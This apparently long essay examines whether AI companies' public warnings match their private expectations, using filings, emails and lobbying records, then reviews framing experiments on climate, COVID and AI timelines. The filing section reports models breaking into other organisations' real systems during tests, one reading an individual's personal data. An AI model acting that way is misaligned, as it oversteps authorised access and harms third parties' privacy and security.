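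The harder problem is that employees' views are not independent of those of their chief executive, Dario Amodei. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join Anthropic, and once there, they hear from him often. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that he leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Employees' agreement with him is good evidence that Anthropic tells the public and its staff the same thing, but weaker evidence that he is right.

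Public and private expectations do not fully match, and Amodei's public forecast is bold even by the standards of his company. He wrote in January that AI would very probably be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, but up to half of the employees who responded did not expect it to be able to do even 80% of their own work by 2030.

### What a securities filing can show

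On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the United States, investors can sue a company if its registration statement contains a false claim about something important or leaves out something they needed to know. The filing is therefore more trustworthy than an essay, but mainly because it is less likely to hide a danger. Listing an unlikely danger does a company very little harm and gives it some protection in court, so lawyers list almost everything.

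Anthropic's list is still unusual. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warns that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Anthropic acknowledges that this concern exists "within our organization". Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

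These warnings show that the company's lawyers thought the risks worth mentioning, but "could" is compatible with almost any probability, and an investor who read only that word might have imagined something closer to one in a million. Nolan, however, reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, sees a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade.

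Statements about the present are better evidence because someone can check them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, gained administrator access and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that its ability to measure how well it has aligned them may decline. This matches what Amodei and Pachocki have said publicly.

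Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), by contrast, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Both reactions are reasonable, because the filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with Amodei's essays. If Anthropic adjusts its views for investors, it seems to make AI sound less dangerous to them than to the general public.

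Mowshowitz also infers from the filing that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. In September, Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, partly because of this feedback loop. These positions are compatible if Anthropic wants a collective slowdown and will keep racing until it gets one, which is roughly what Amodei says in public. But a reader of his September essay could easily miss how much the company's future depends on the process he wants to limit.

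Ordinary shareholders will have little power to punish Anthropic for alarming them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This makes frank warnings less risky for Anthropic than for a company whose shareholders could replace its leaders.

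Anthropic's spending is harder to fake than its public statements. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, some of which it must pay even if customers use less AI than it expects. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue. A company that privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts. But the contracts are much weaker evidence of whether it expects AI to be dangerous, because a company that expected AI to be enormously useful and perfectly safe would buy the same computers.

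### How much of the work AI already does

If Anthropic expects AI to take over its research, it should be reorganising itself accordingly, and Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) find in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that it is. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of hiring, and managers increasingly looked for judgment and autonomy over technical expertise. Output per person rose, including when the researchers followed the same employees over time as they took up new tools.

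The six-to-one ratio is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does, because an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Anthropic also sells these agents, and reporting that they make its own staff more productive helps it do so. The hiring decisions are more convincing, because a company that stopped training junior engineers and later needed them would have a serious problem.

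Wilmers and colleagues also report that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to keep track of it. This fits OpenAI's figures on how often its agents needed human help. People inside Anthropic can therefore see a reason to expect very fast progress, but also a reason to expect limited human attention to slow it down.

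METR does not sell AI models, so its assessment is the best check on what the companies say. It partly supports Amodei's claim of an acceleration. No outside assessment of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta is as detailed.

### OpenAI's emails and testimony

OpenAI's early private correspondence is unusually accessible because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left, sued the organisation in 2024, and both sides released old emails to support their case.

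In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. In this case his public view was the same as his private one. A few months earlier he had written in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

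In January 2016, just after OpenAI had launched with a promise to share its research widely, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article by Scott Alexander. Alexander worried that publishing everything would help someone careless build an unsafe AI that then improved itself extremely fast. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. So OpenAI's leaders discussed a sudden takeoff in private while their public promise of openness helped them hire.

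The emails are seriously limited as evidence because lawyers chose which ones to release, and most are about who would control OpenAI and whether it would remain a non-profit. The depositions have similar limits. Sutskever testified in 2025 about a memo in which he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" to colleagues, an accusation based partly on material from another executive. The memo bears on Altman's general credibility, but it was about how he managed people and doesn't show that he misrepresented his forecasts.

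Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 is more relevant. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman, who was under oath, talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then told the senators that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Altman said only after this that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

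Two weeks later, he signed a one-sentence public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Nothing he told the senators was false, and he asked them to create an agency to license the most powerful models. But he accepted a milder version of his own view when a senator offered it. This is the clearest example here of an AI executive playing down the danger when speaking to policymakers, though both statements were public, so anyone could compare them.

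### Lobbying against the warnings

Companies spend money and risk political goodwill when they lobby, so their lobbying shows what they want more reliably than their essays do. OpenAI's lobbying has often not matched its warnings. In 2022, while European officials were deciding how strictly to regulate language models, it told them that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In 2024, about a year after Altman had asked for licences, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models but no licences. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

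Brockman was also among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. In November 2026, he and Altman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes. They may have changed their minds, or they may prefer one national or international rule to fifty state ones, which is the reason OpenAI gave for opposing SB 1047. A company that sincerely holds this view should work about as hard for the national rule as it did against the state one.

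Anthropic's actions match its public statements more closely, with some exceptions. In 2024, it asked California to remove the part of SB 1047 that let the state act before any harm occurred, which seems inconsistent with its concern about irreversible harm. After the legislature weakened the bill, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It supported a later California transparency law, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

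Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Meta set up its own political funds to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta's actions are at least consistent with Zuckerberg's public worry about concentrated control of AI.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

Many people suspect that warnings of catastrophe are a way of selling AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies worth trillions of dollars need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. He accepts that the risks can be real, and thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement.

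Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as its use in war and surveillance. She notes that executives called for a slowdown in September, just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She also argues that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

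The usual reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing is that the people giving them make sacrifices to do so. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before it went public, and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Other criticism is even less likely to help the company's sales. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Companies have made sacrifices too, since both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training runs in the autumn.

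This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the warnings are invented. The 2015 emails also support it, because Altman and Musk were discussing the danger before they had anything to sell. But it doesn't answer Serazio or Lennard, who both say their arguments hold whatever the executives believe. To answer them, we would need to know how the warnings affect sales, investment and public attention.

Neither of them measures this, and the evidence they mention does not much support the advertising theory. Serazio examined more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. When companies pay for advertising, they show people using AI for ordinary tasks. Lennard notes that AI shares fell in the days around the September warnings. A successful sales pitch should have raised them, though share prices move for many reasons. But Anthropic ended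 its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, so 93 pages of risks clearly didn't deter investors.

A subtler version of the charge fits Anthropic better. If its "Race to the Top" works, and customers and recruits want a careful company, warnings about AI in general would make Anthropic more attractive. It would then have a commercial reason to describe the danger as large but manageable by people like its own staff.

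### What each company seems to believe

**Anthropic** probably believes most of what it tells the public. Its staff survey, hiring, spending and disclosures all fit a company that expects very fast progress. Nolan's October article recounts that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to permit every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about how governments use AI, not how fast it improves, but it shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business to keep its word. Where its statements and expectations differ, Anthropic plays the danger down, in its filing and in its lobbying on SB 1047.

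**OpenAI** has the largest gap between its private concerns and its public conduct. Its founders worried about a sudden takeoff from the start, yet in 2025 Altman described a gentle transition while the company resisted several attempts to regulate it. The employee's statement that the attitude in "An Alien Mind" had always been common inside the company is further evidence of this gap. There is little sign that OpenAI exaggerated the capabilities it expected AI to have, although Altman overestimated how quickly AI would disrupt the economy.

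**Google DeepMind** is hard to judge because there is no staff survey or court archive to compare with Hassabis's interviews. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, its founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale, which suggests they took the dangers seriously even when they had something to lose. Hassabis also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But Google lobbies for the whole company, so its opposition to a bill may not reflect his views.

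**Meta** spends and lobbies in line with Zuckerberg's essays, but its leaders contradict each other in public. Zuckerberg wants several companies to build self-improving AI at about the same time, while Wang doubts that people can control it. Outsiders can't tell whose position is closer to the company's private view until more of its internal documents become public.

### Sincere people can be wrong

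None of this shows that the forecasts are accurate. But AI company employees see unreleased models months before anyone else, so they should be better than outsiders at predicting what AI will soon be able to do. The first results support their forecasts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude came about three months after Anthropic surveyed its staff. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few discoveries have a better claim to being Nobel-level.

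Their advantage is much smaller when they predict AI's effects on the economy. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. An engineer who sees the next model early does not learn from it how quickly hospitals will use it. An employee can therefore predict the Nobel-level discovery correctly but still be badly wrong about 17% growth.

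## A climate experiment on gradual and sudden change

Even a sincere and accurate forecast can calm or alarm people depending on how someone presents it. To measure how much it matters whether a change looks gradual or sudden, researchers would have to vary only that and keep the change's size, speed and date the same. They have come close to doing this for climate change.

### The lake that stopped freezing

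Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze solid every winter. In 2020 Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, interviewed residents who remembered skating there. They had noticed they were skating less, but Liu told Grist that they didn't necessarily connect this with climate change.

Liu then ran an experiment with Jake Snell, Thomas Griffiths and Rachit Dubey, published as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. Each person saw one of two randomly assigned graphs covering 1939 to 2019, showing either the average winter temperature each year or only whether the lake had frozen. Everyone then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

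The average rating was 6.6 in the temperature group and 7.5 in the lake group, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Across 799 participants, the effect size was d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the lake group would give a higher rating than a random member of the temperature group about 61% of the time.

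The result held with real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere, where the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. Grist reports that the difference persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures to make the warming obvious.

Losing a skating tradition is sad in a way that a milder winter isn't, which could explain why the two groups responded differently. But sadness doesn't easily explain why the lake group also thought that the temperature had risen more, even though only the other group had seen any temperatures. Still, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the project, says that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could both play a role.

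### An illusion of sudden shifts

Liu and colleagues think yes-or-no data make people see a sudden shift that isn't there. Suppose the average winter temperature at a lake starts 2 degrees below the point at which the lake freezes and rises steadily to 2 degrees above it over 80 years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees between individual winters. The chance of ice then falls from 91% at the start to 75% after 20 years, 50% after 40, 25% after 60 and 9% at the end. No year is a turning point, but a graph of whether the lake froze each winter begins with long runs of ice and ends with long runs of open water, so people may naturally look for the year when the change happened.

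In a follow-up with 398 people, the researchers asked whether participants noticed a point where the pattern changed. More people did in the lake group (73%) than in the temperature group (56%), and the lake group agreed more about when the change happened. People who noticed a change also rated the impact of climate change higher, whichever graph they had seen. This fits the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who already worry about the climate may be more likely to notice a change.

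This experiment is the cleanest available test of whether showing change as gradual or sudden affects people's ratings. Both groups see the same warming over the same 80 years, so neither the amount of warming nor its date can explain the difference in their ratings.

Dubey told Grist that the team was "literally showing them the same trend, just in different formats", but the experiment is not quite equivalence framing. The team used two datasets with matching correlations, and nobody could work out the temperatures from the ice record. The lake graph also gives people a partly false impression, even though every point on it is accurate. Jennifer Marlon of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication thought such graphs could convey urgency, but warned that they tend to lose complexity.

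### From ice to AI

The nearest equivalent for AI would be to show one group a rising test score and another a list of tasks marked "cannot" or "can". Suppose an AI system's success rate at repairing faulty software rises by ten percentage points a year:

| Year | Success rate | If "can" means at least 50% | If "can" means at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Cannot | Cannot |
| 2 | 40% | Cannot | Cannot |
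| 3 | 50% | Can | Cannot |
| 4 | 60% | Can | Cannot |
| 5 | 70% | Can | Cannot |
| 6 | 80% | Can | Can |

Either list makes a steady rise look like a sudden change, as the lake graph does. But unlike the point at which a lake freezes, the point at which an AI system "can" do something depends on a threshold chosen by whoever writes the list. Here, that choice moves the apparent breakthrough by three years.

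Specialists face the same problem with METR's task-length curve, which summarizes many passes and failures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) plots the underlying success rates for tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Between one model and the next, the horizon almost quadruples, from 4 minutes to 15, but the success rates rise much less than they do between other pairs of successive models.

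The researchers knew that the lake's trend was gradual, so anyone who saw a sudden break was mistaken, but someone who sees a sudden break in AI progress might be right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release. People also dispute the overall trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. METR later found an acceleration at Anthropic, which makes this conclusion hard to believe, but the paper shows that researchers can fit very different shapes to the same results.

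There are other reasons to doubt that the effect would transfer to AI. The lake graph shows people losing something they liked, while a list of AI abilities shows a gain, and a reader might be relieved to learn that a system "can diagnose a rare disease". Participants also already knew that warming was supposed to be bad, whereas many people have no settled view of what a better AI system would mean for them.

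Most importantly, Liu and colleagues measured perceived impact, not support for any policy. The two often go together. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly preferred regulation aimed at safety over regulation aimed at innovation. But this is a correlation, and even if perceived impact does influence support, the effect on support would be smaller. For example, if raising perceived impact by one standard deviation raised support by 0.3, an effect of 0.40 on perceived impact would produce an effect of 0.12 on support.

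### Tipping points that alarmed nobody

Another climate experiment compares forecasts, which makes it closer to how people argue about AI. In *Tipping points ahead?*, Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022) told one group that unchecked emissions would bring a constant rise in temperature, and another that they would bring abrupt changes once warming passed certain thresholds. Both groups also watched an animated line, which rose steadily for the first group and curved upwards for the second. Both messages ended with the same warning that the changes might exceed what civilisation could adapt to. A third group read a general warning, and a fourth read nothing.

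People who read the abrupt forecast rated sudden climate shifts as more likely than those who read the gradual one (d = 0.54), but the two groups perceived about the same level of risk, averaging 5.67 and 5.64 on a 7-point scale. Participants could also promise part of a possible €50 prize to an environmental organisation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they offered, and both offered about €7 more than people who had read nothing.

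With fewer than 90 people in each of these two groups, the effect on perceived risk could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.26 to 0.33. An effect as large as 0.40 is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Most participants were young Germans who already took climate change seriously, so a stronger warning had little room to raise their concern. The graphs also had no dates or concrete consequences, whereas the lake graph had both.

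So people can accept that a change will be sudden without finding it more dangerous. An audience told to expect an abrupt takeoff might likewise change its expectations about AI without changing its opinion of AI regulation. The forecast of abrupt climate change also didn't make people feel more helpless, which may partly reassure those who fear that talk of tipping points causes resignation.

### Exponential growth bias

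People also misjudge gradual change when the graph is accurate and nobody is trying to persuade them. They tend to imagine exponential growth as a straight line. Psychologists have studied this error, which they call exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that the bias affects even people with advanced training in mathematics.

The coronavirus let researchers test whether correcting this error changes political opinions. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of cases on each of the past five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the recent ones, as one would expect if they assumed linear growth.

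In another of their studies, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. That is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Half the participants first guessed the number for every third day. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed the final number immediately, and they were significantly more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. In a separate study, a short reminder about doubling also raised support.

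Unlike the lake experiment, this research measured support for a policy, and it didn't need to make anything look sudden. A speaker could describe AI progress as a smooth curve, as Altman does, and still increase support for safety measures by helping listeners work out where the curve leads. But the virus was an immediate threat to the participants, and distancing was an obvious way to slow its spread. People who grasp how fast AI is improving still have to decide whether that is bad and whether an audit would help.

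Knowing about the bias toward underestimating exponential growth isn't enough to avoid it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most people correctly expected others to underestimate the growth, then underestimated it themselves. Giving the doubling time instead of a daily growth rate reduced the error, which is a reason to describe AI progress in doublings.

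The closest research on AI is by Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner. In their two experiments with several hundred Americans, people underestimated AI because of exponential growth bias, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. Some people also rejected unwelcome conclusions that followed from their own predicted growth rates, so better arithmetic may not be enough. The article illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times and puts the result at more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times more.

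### When nobody knows where the threshold is

People who warn of a sudden break often hope that fear of it will make companies and countries cooperate. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a version of this hope in a game played for money, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students in groups of ten could each contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the contributor. A cheap chip therefore cost its contributor more than it returned, but earned the group €0.50 in total.

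In the main version, everyone also lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, added a version with no catastrophe, to represent gradual change:

| Threshold | Best total for the group | Average total | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 chips | 49 | No catastrophe possible |
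| Exactly 150 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Somewhere between 100 and 200 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else has contributed 15 chips, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group's total is in that range, an extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 including the usual payment, so a selfish player won't spend €1 on it. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but the group can't make anyone buy it.

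Groups still cooperated when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss. The penalty could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. This suggests that developers could cooperate even if they disagreed about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, as long as they agreed on where the danger began. The comparison is limited, because all the players knew that crossing the threshold would cost them money, while some people doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

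These results both support and undermine the case for discontinuous framing. Players facing an uncertain catastrophe contributed 57% more than players facing gradual losses, but still far too little. AI resembles this version of the game more than the one with a known threshold, because nobody can name the capability at which people would lose control, or even give agreed odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered particularly badly when players didn't know the odds of where the threshold lay.

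Better warnings might help, but they would have to be very precise. In a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, no groups avoided catastrophe when the threshold could lie anywhere between 140 and 160, and 40% did when it could lie anywhere between 145 and 155. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game, and some groups received a warning halfway through. Warnings that narrowed the threshold to within 10% of its true average improved cooperation, though not reliably enough to prevent catastrophe. Cooperation didn't improve when warnings narrowed it only to within 30%.

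The games changed the facts that players faced and used neutral wording, so they don't test how the public responds to a message. The games are better models of rival companies or governments, which bear the burden of restraint themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should concentrate on enforcement, for example through trade restrictions on countries that stay out of a treaty. Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI doesn't depend on a known threshold, but it would still need to be enforced.

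### No direct test for AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that presents the same AI trend as gradual to one group and sudden to another, then measures support for safety measures. The nearest studies vary something else:

- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varies whether texts describe AI in human terms, and adds a set of articles about severe risks.
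- *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) discusses exponential growth bias, but its message test compares themes such as jobs, children and extinction.
- An experiment on AI timelines varies the date when AI will arrive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts gradual and sudden AI catastrophes in a theoretical argument, but does not test either on an audience. The registered trial *Anticipating AI*, which concerns beliefs about technological progress, may still produce a relevant result. Its intervention was due to finish in September 2026. Its public entry does not include the design, and its subtitle mentions learning decisions, not policy.

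A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show one group a set of AI test results as a rising score, and show another group the same results, with the same tasks and dates, as a list of what AI "cannot" and "can" do. They could then ask both groups about audits, slowdowns and pauses. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, they would need about 400 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.12 they would need about 1,100.

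## Telling people that AI will arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different forecasts of when AI would cause widespread job losses, to test whether a nearer date makes people more worried. According to the abstract of their article in The Journal of Politics, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer dates generally made people neither more concerned nor more supportive of government action.

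### The experiment

Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that such AI would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The control group read no forecast.

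Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were. They also rated how worried they were about losing work and how much they supported policies including a universal basic income, job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Taken together, the people who read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

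UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is less clear about the effect of the date. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The abstract is more reliable, and it does not support the idea that a nearer date is more alarming. The forecasts also did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when the job losses would happen.

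Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026. Chance could also explain the result. If all three forecasts had the same modest effect, one could easily reach statistical significance while the other two fell just short.

If credibility is the explanation, the experiment varied more than the date. A reader who sees "2026" may also conclude that the experts are exaggerating, which could cancel out any extra urgency. "Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments", a 2018 paper that Zhang co-wrote, describes how changing one detail of a scenario can change what people assume about the rest. If credibility matters in this way, the result may also be out of date. In March 2024, few people had seen an AI system do a day's work unaided, so a two-year forecast was much harder to believe than it would be now.

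### Why a nearer date might matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people picture near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. On this theory, a worker told that AI will arrive in 2026 should picture an office with fewer people in it, while one told that it will arrive in 2060 should think vaguely about "the future of work". The concrete picture should worry people more, and the worry should increase their support for action.

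The first step of this argument now looks weak. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) repeated a classic 1998 experiment on distance in time with 2,941 people, as part of a project involving 78 laboratories. The experiment measured whether people described actions by their purpose or by their concrete steps, such as locking a door as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". The new estimate of the effect was d = 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16), compared with 0.92 in the original.

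Most of the participants were students, and Calderon and colleagues did not test whether abstract thinking changes anyone's worries or decisions. But if moving an event in time barely changes how people picture it, this mechanism can't do much to change their politics, and Menon and Zhang's result is about what one would expect. A nearer date could still matter for other reasons, such as leaving less time to prepare.

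### The smallest effect the experiment could detect

A result of "no significant effect" only means something if the experiment was large enough to find an effect. With 2,440 people in four groups, there were about 610 in each. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the truth by chance, is roughly the following for the difference between two groups, in units of Cohen's d:

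standard error = √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057

By the usual 5% standard, an estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 0.11. But a true effect of exactly 0.11 would reach that line only half the time, because chance pushes half of all estimates below the true value. To have an 80% chance of success, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

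smallest reliably detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.057 ≈ 0.16

0.16 is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, so Menon and Zhang can rule out a dramatic response. They would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 0.40 in the lake-freeze experiment.

A change of 0.16 standard deviations is 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, because the standard deviation of the answers is 50 points. If the 2026 forecast had raised support for a policy from 50% to 55%, the experiment would have had only about a 42% chance of finding a significant difference.

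Sample size may also help explain why the forecasts clearly affected concern only when Menon and Zhang combined the groups that read them. Comparing about 1,830 people who read any forecast with 610 who read none lowers the smallest reliably detectable effect to about 0.13. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and education could lower all these figures a little further.

### What a change of date leaves out

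The experiment varied when AI would arrive but not whether it would arrive gradually or suddenly. The 2026 date implied fast change, since it was less than three years away, but readers had to infer this. Researchers could separate the effects of timing and pace by giving people either a near or a distant date and combining each with either a steady or an abrupt path.

The policies were also mostly about coping with unemployment. Retraining and a basic income help people live with the effects of AI, while audits, slowdowns and pauses are meant to prevent harm. A nearer date could affect support for these two kinds of policy differently. Retraining a nurse takes years, so someone who believes the 2026 forecast could reasonably think it is too late for retraining and still want a pause.

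Telling people that AI would arrive sooner did not increase support for limiting automation either, which was the policy closest to a slowdown. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) reviews research showing that people who feel at risk from technology have views on slowing and regulating it as well as on compensation, so attitudes to jobs and to slowing AI are related. But a limit on replacing office workers is quite different from a limit on training more powerful models.

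Three similar experiments by Zhang, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), also found that learning about automation did not increase support for policies that prepare workers for it.

But an average effect near zero can hide real changes. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect employment. The information made them less worried on average, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. If a forecast raises support for a policy by 10 points in half the population and lowers it by 10 in the other half, average support stays the same but the country is more divided.

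### Political statements about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found in a much larger experiment that messages about AI can change what people want from politicians, at least for a few minutes. The experiment ran in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, and a control group read nothing.

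The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. People had to answer questions about the statement they read correctly to continue, so nearly everyone who finished must have understood it.

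In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The statements changed these shares as follows:

| Statement | People who read it | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2,773 | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | 2,691 | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
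| Pessimistic | 2,650 | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The largest effect, 6.7 points, corresponds to a d of about 0.14. Menon and Zhang's experiment would have had only about a 69% chance of detecting an effect that size, and about a 31% chance for the balanced statement's 4-point effect. So the two studies may disagree less than "no effect" and "significant effect" suggest. The statements also promised government action, which may have made intervention more attractive, whereas Menon and Zhang's texts only made predictions.

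Wanting politicians to act did not clearly lead people to want any particular policy. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. This suggests that thinking about AI for a few minutes makes people more favourable to a range of policies, whatever they have just read.

The petitions are a useful check because signing one takes more effort than answering a question. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on the website. Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not match the real signatures to the statements people had read, so the effects in the table are on what people said they would do. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention, but no more likely to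 say they would ask for it publicly.

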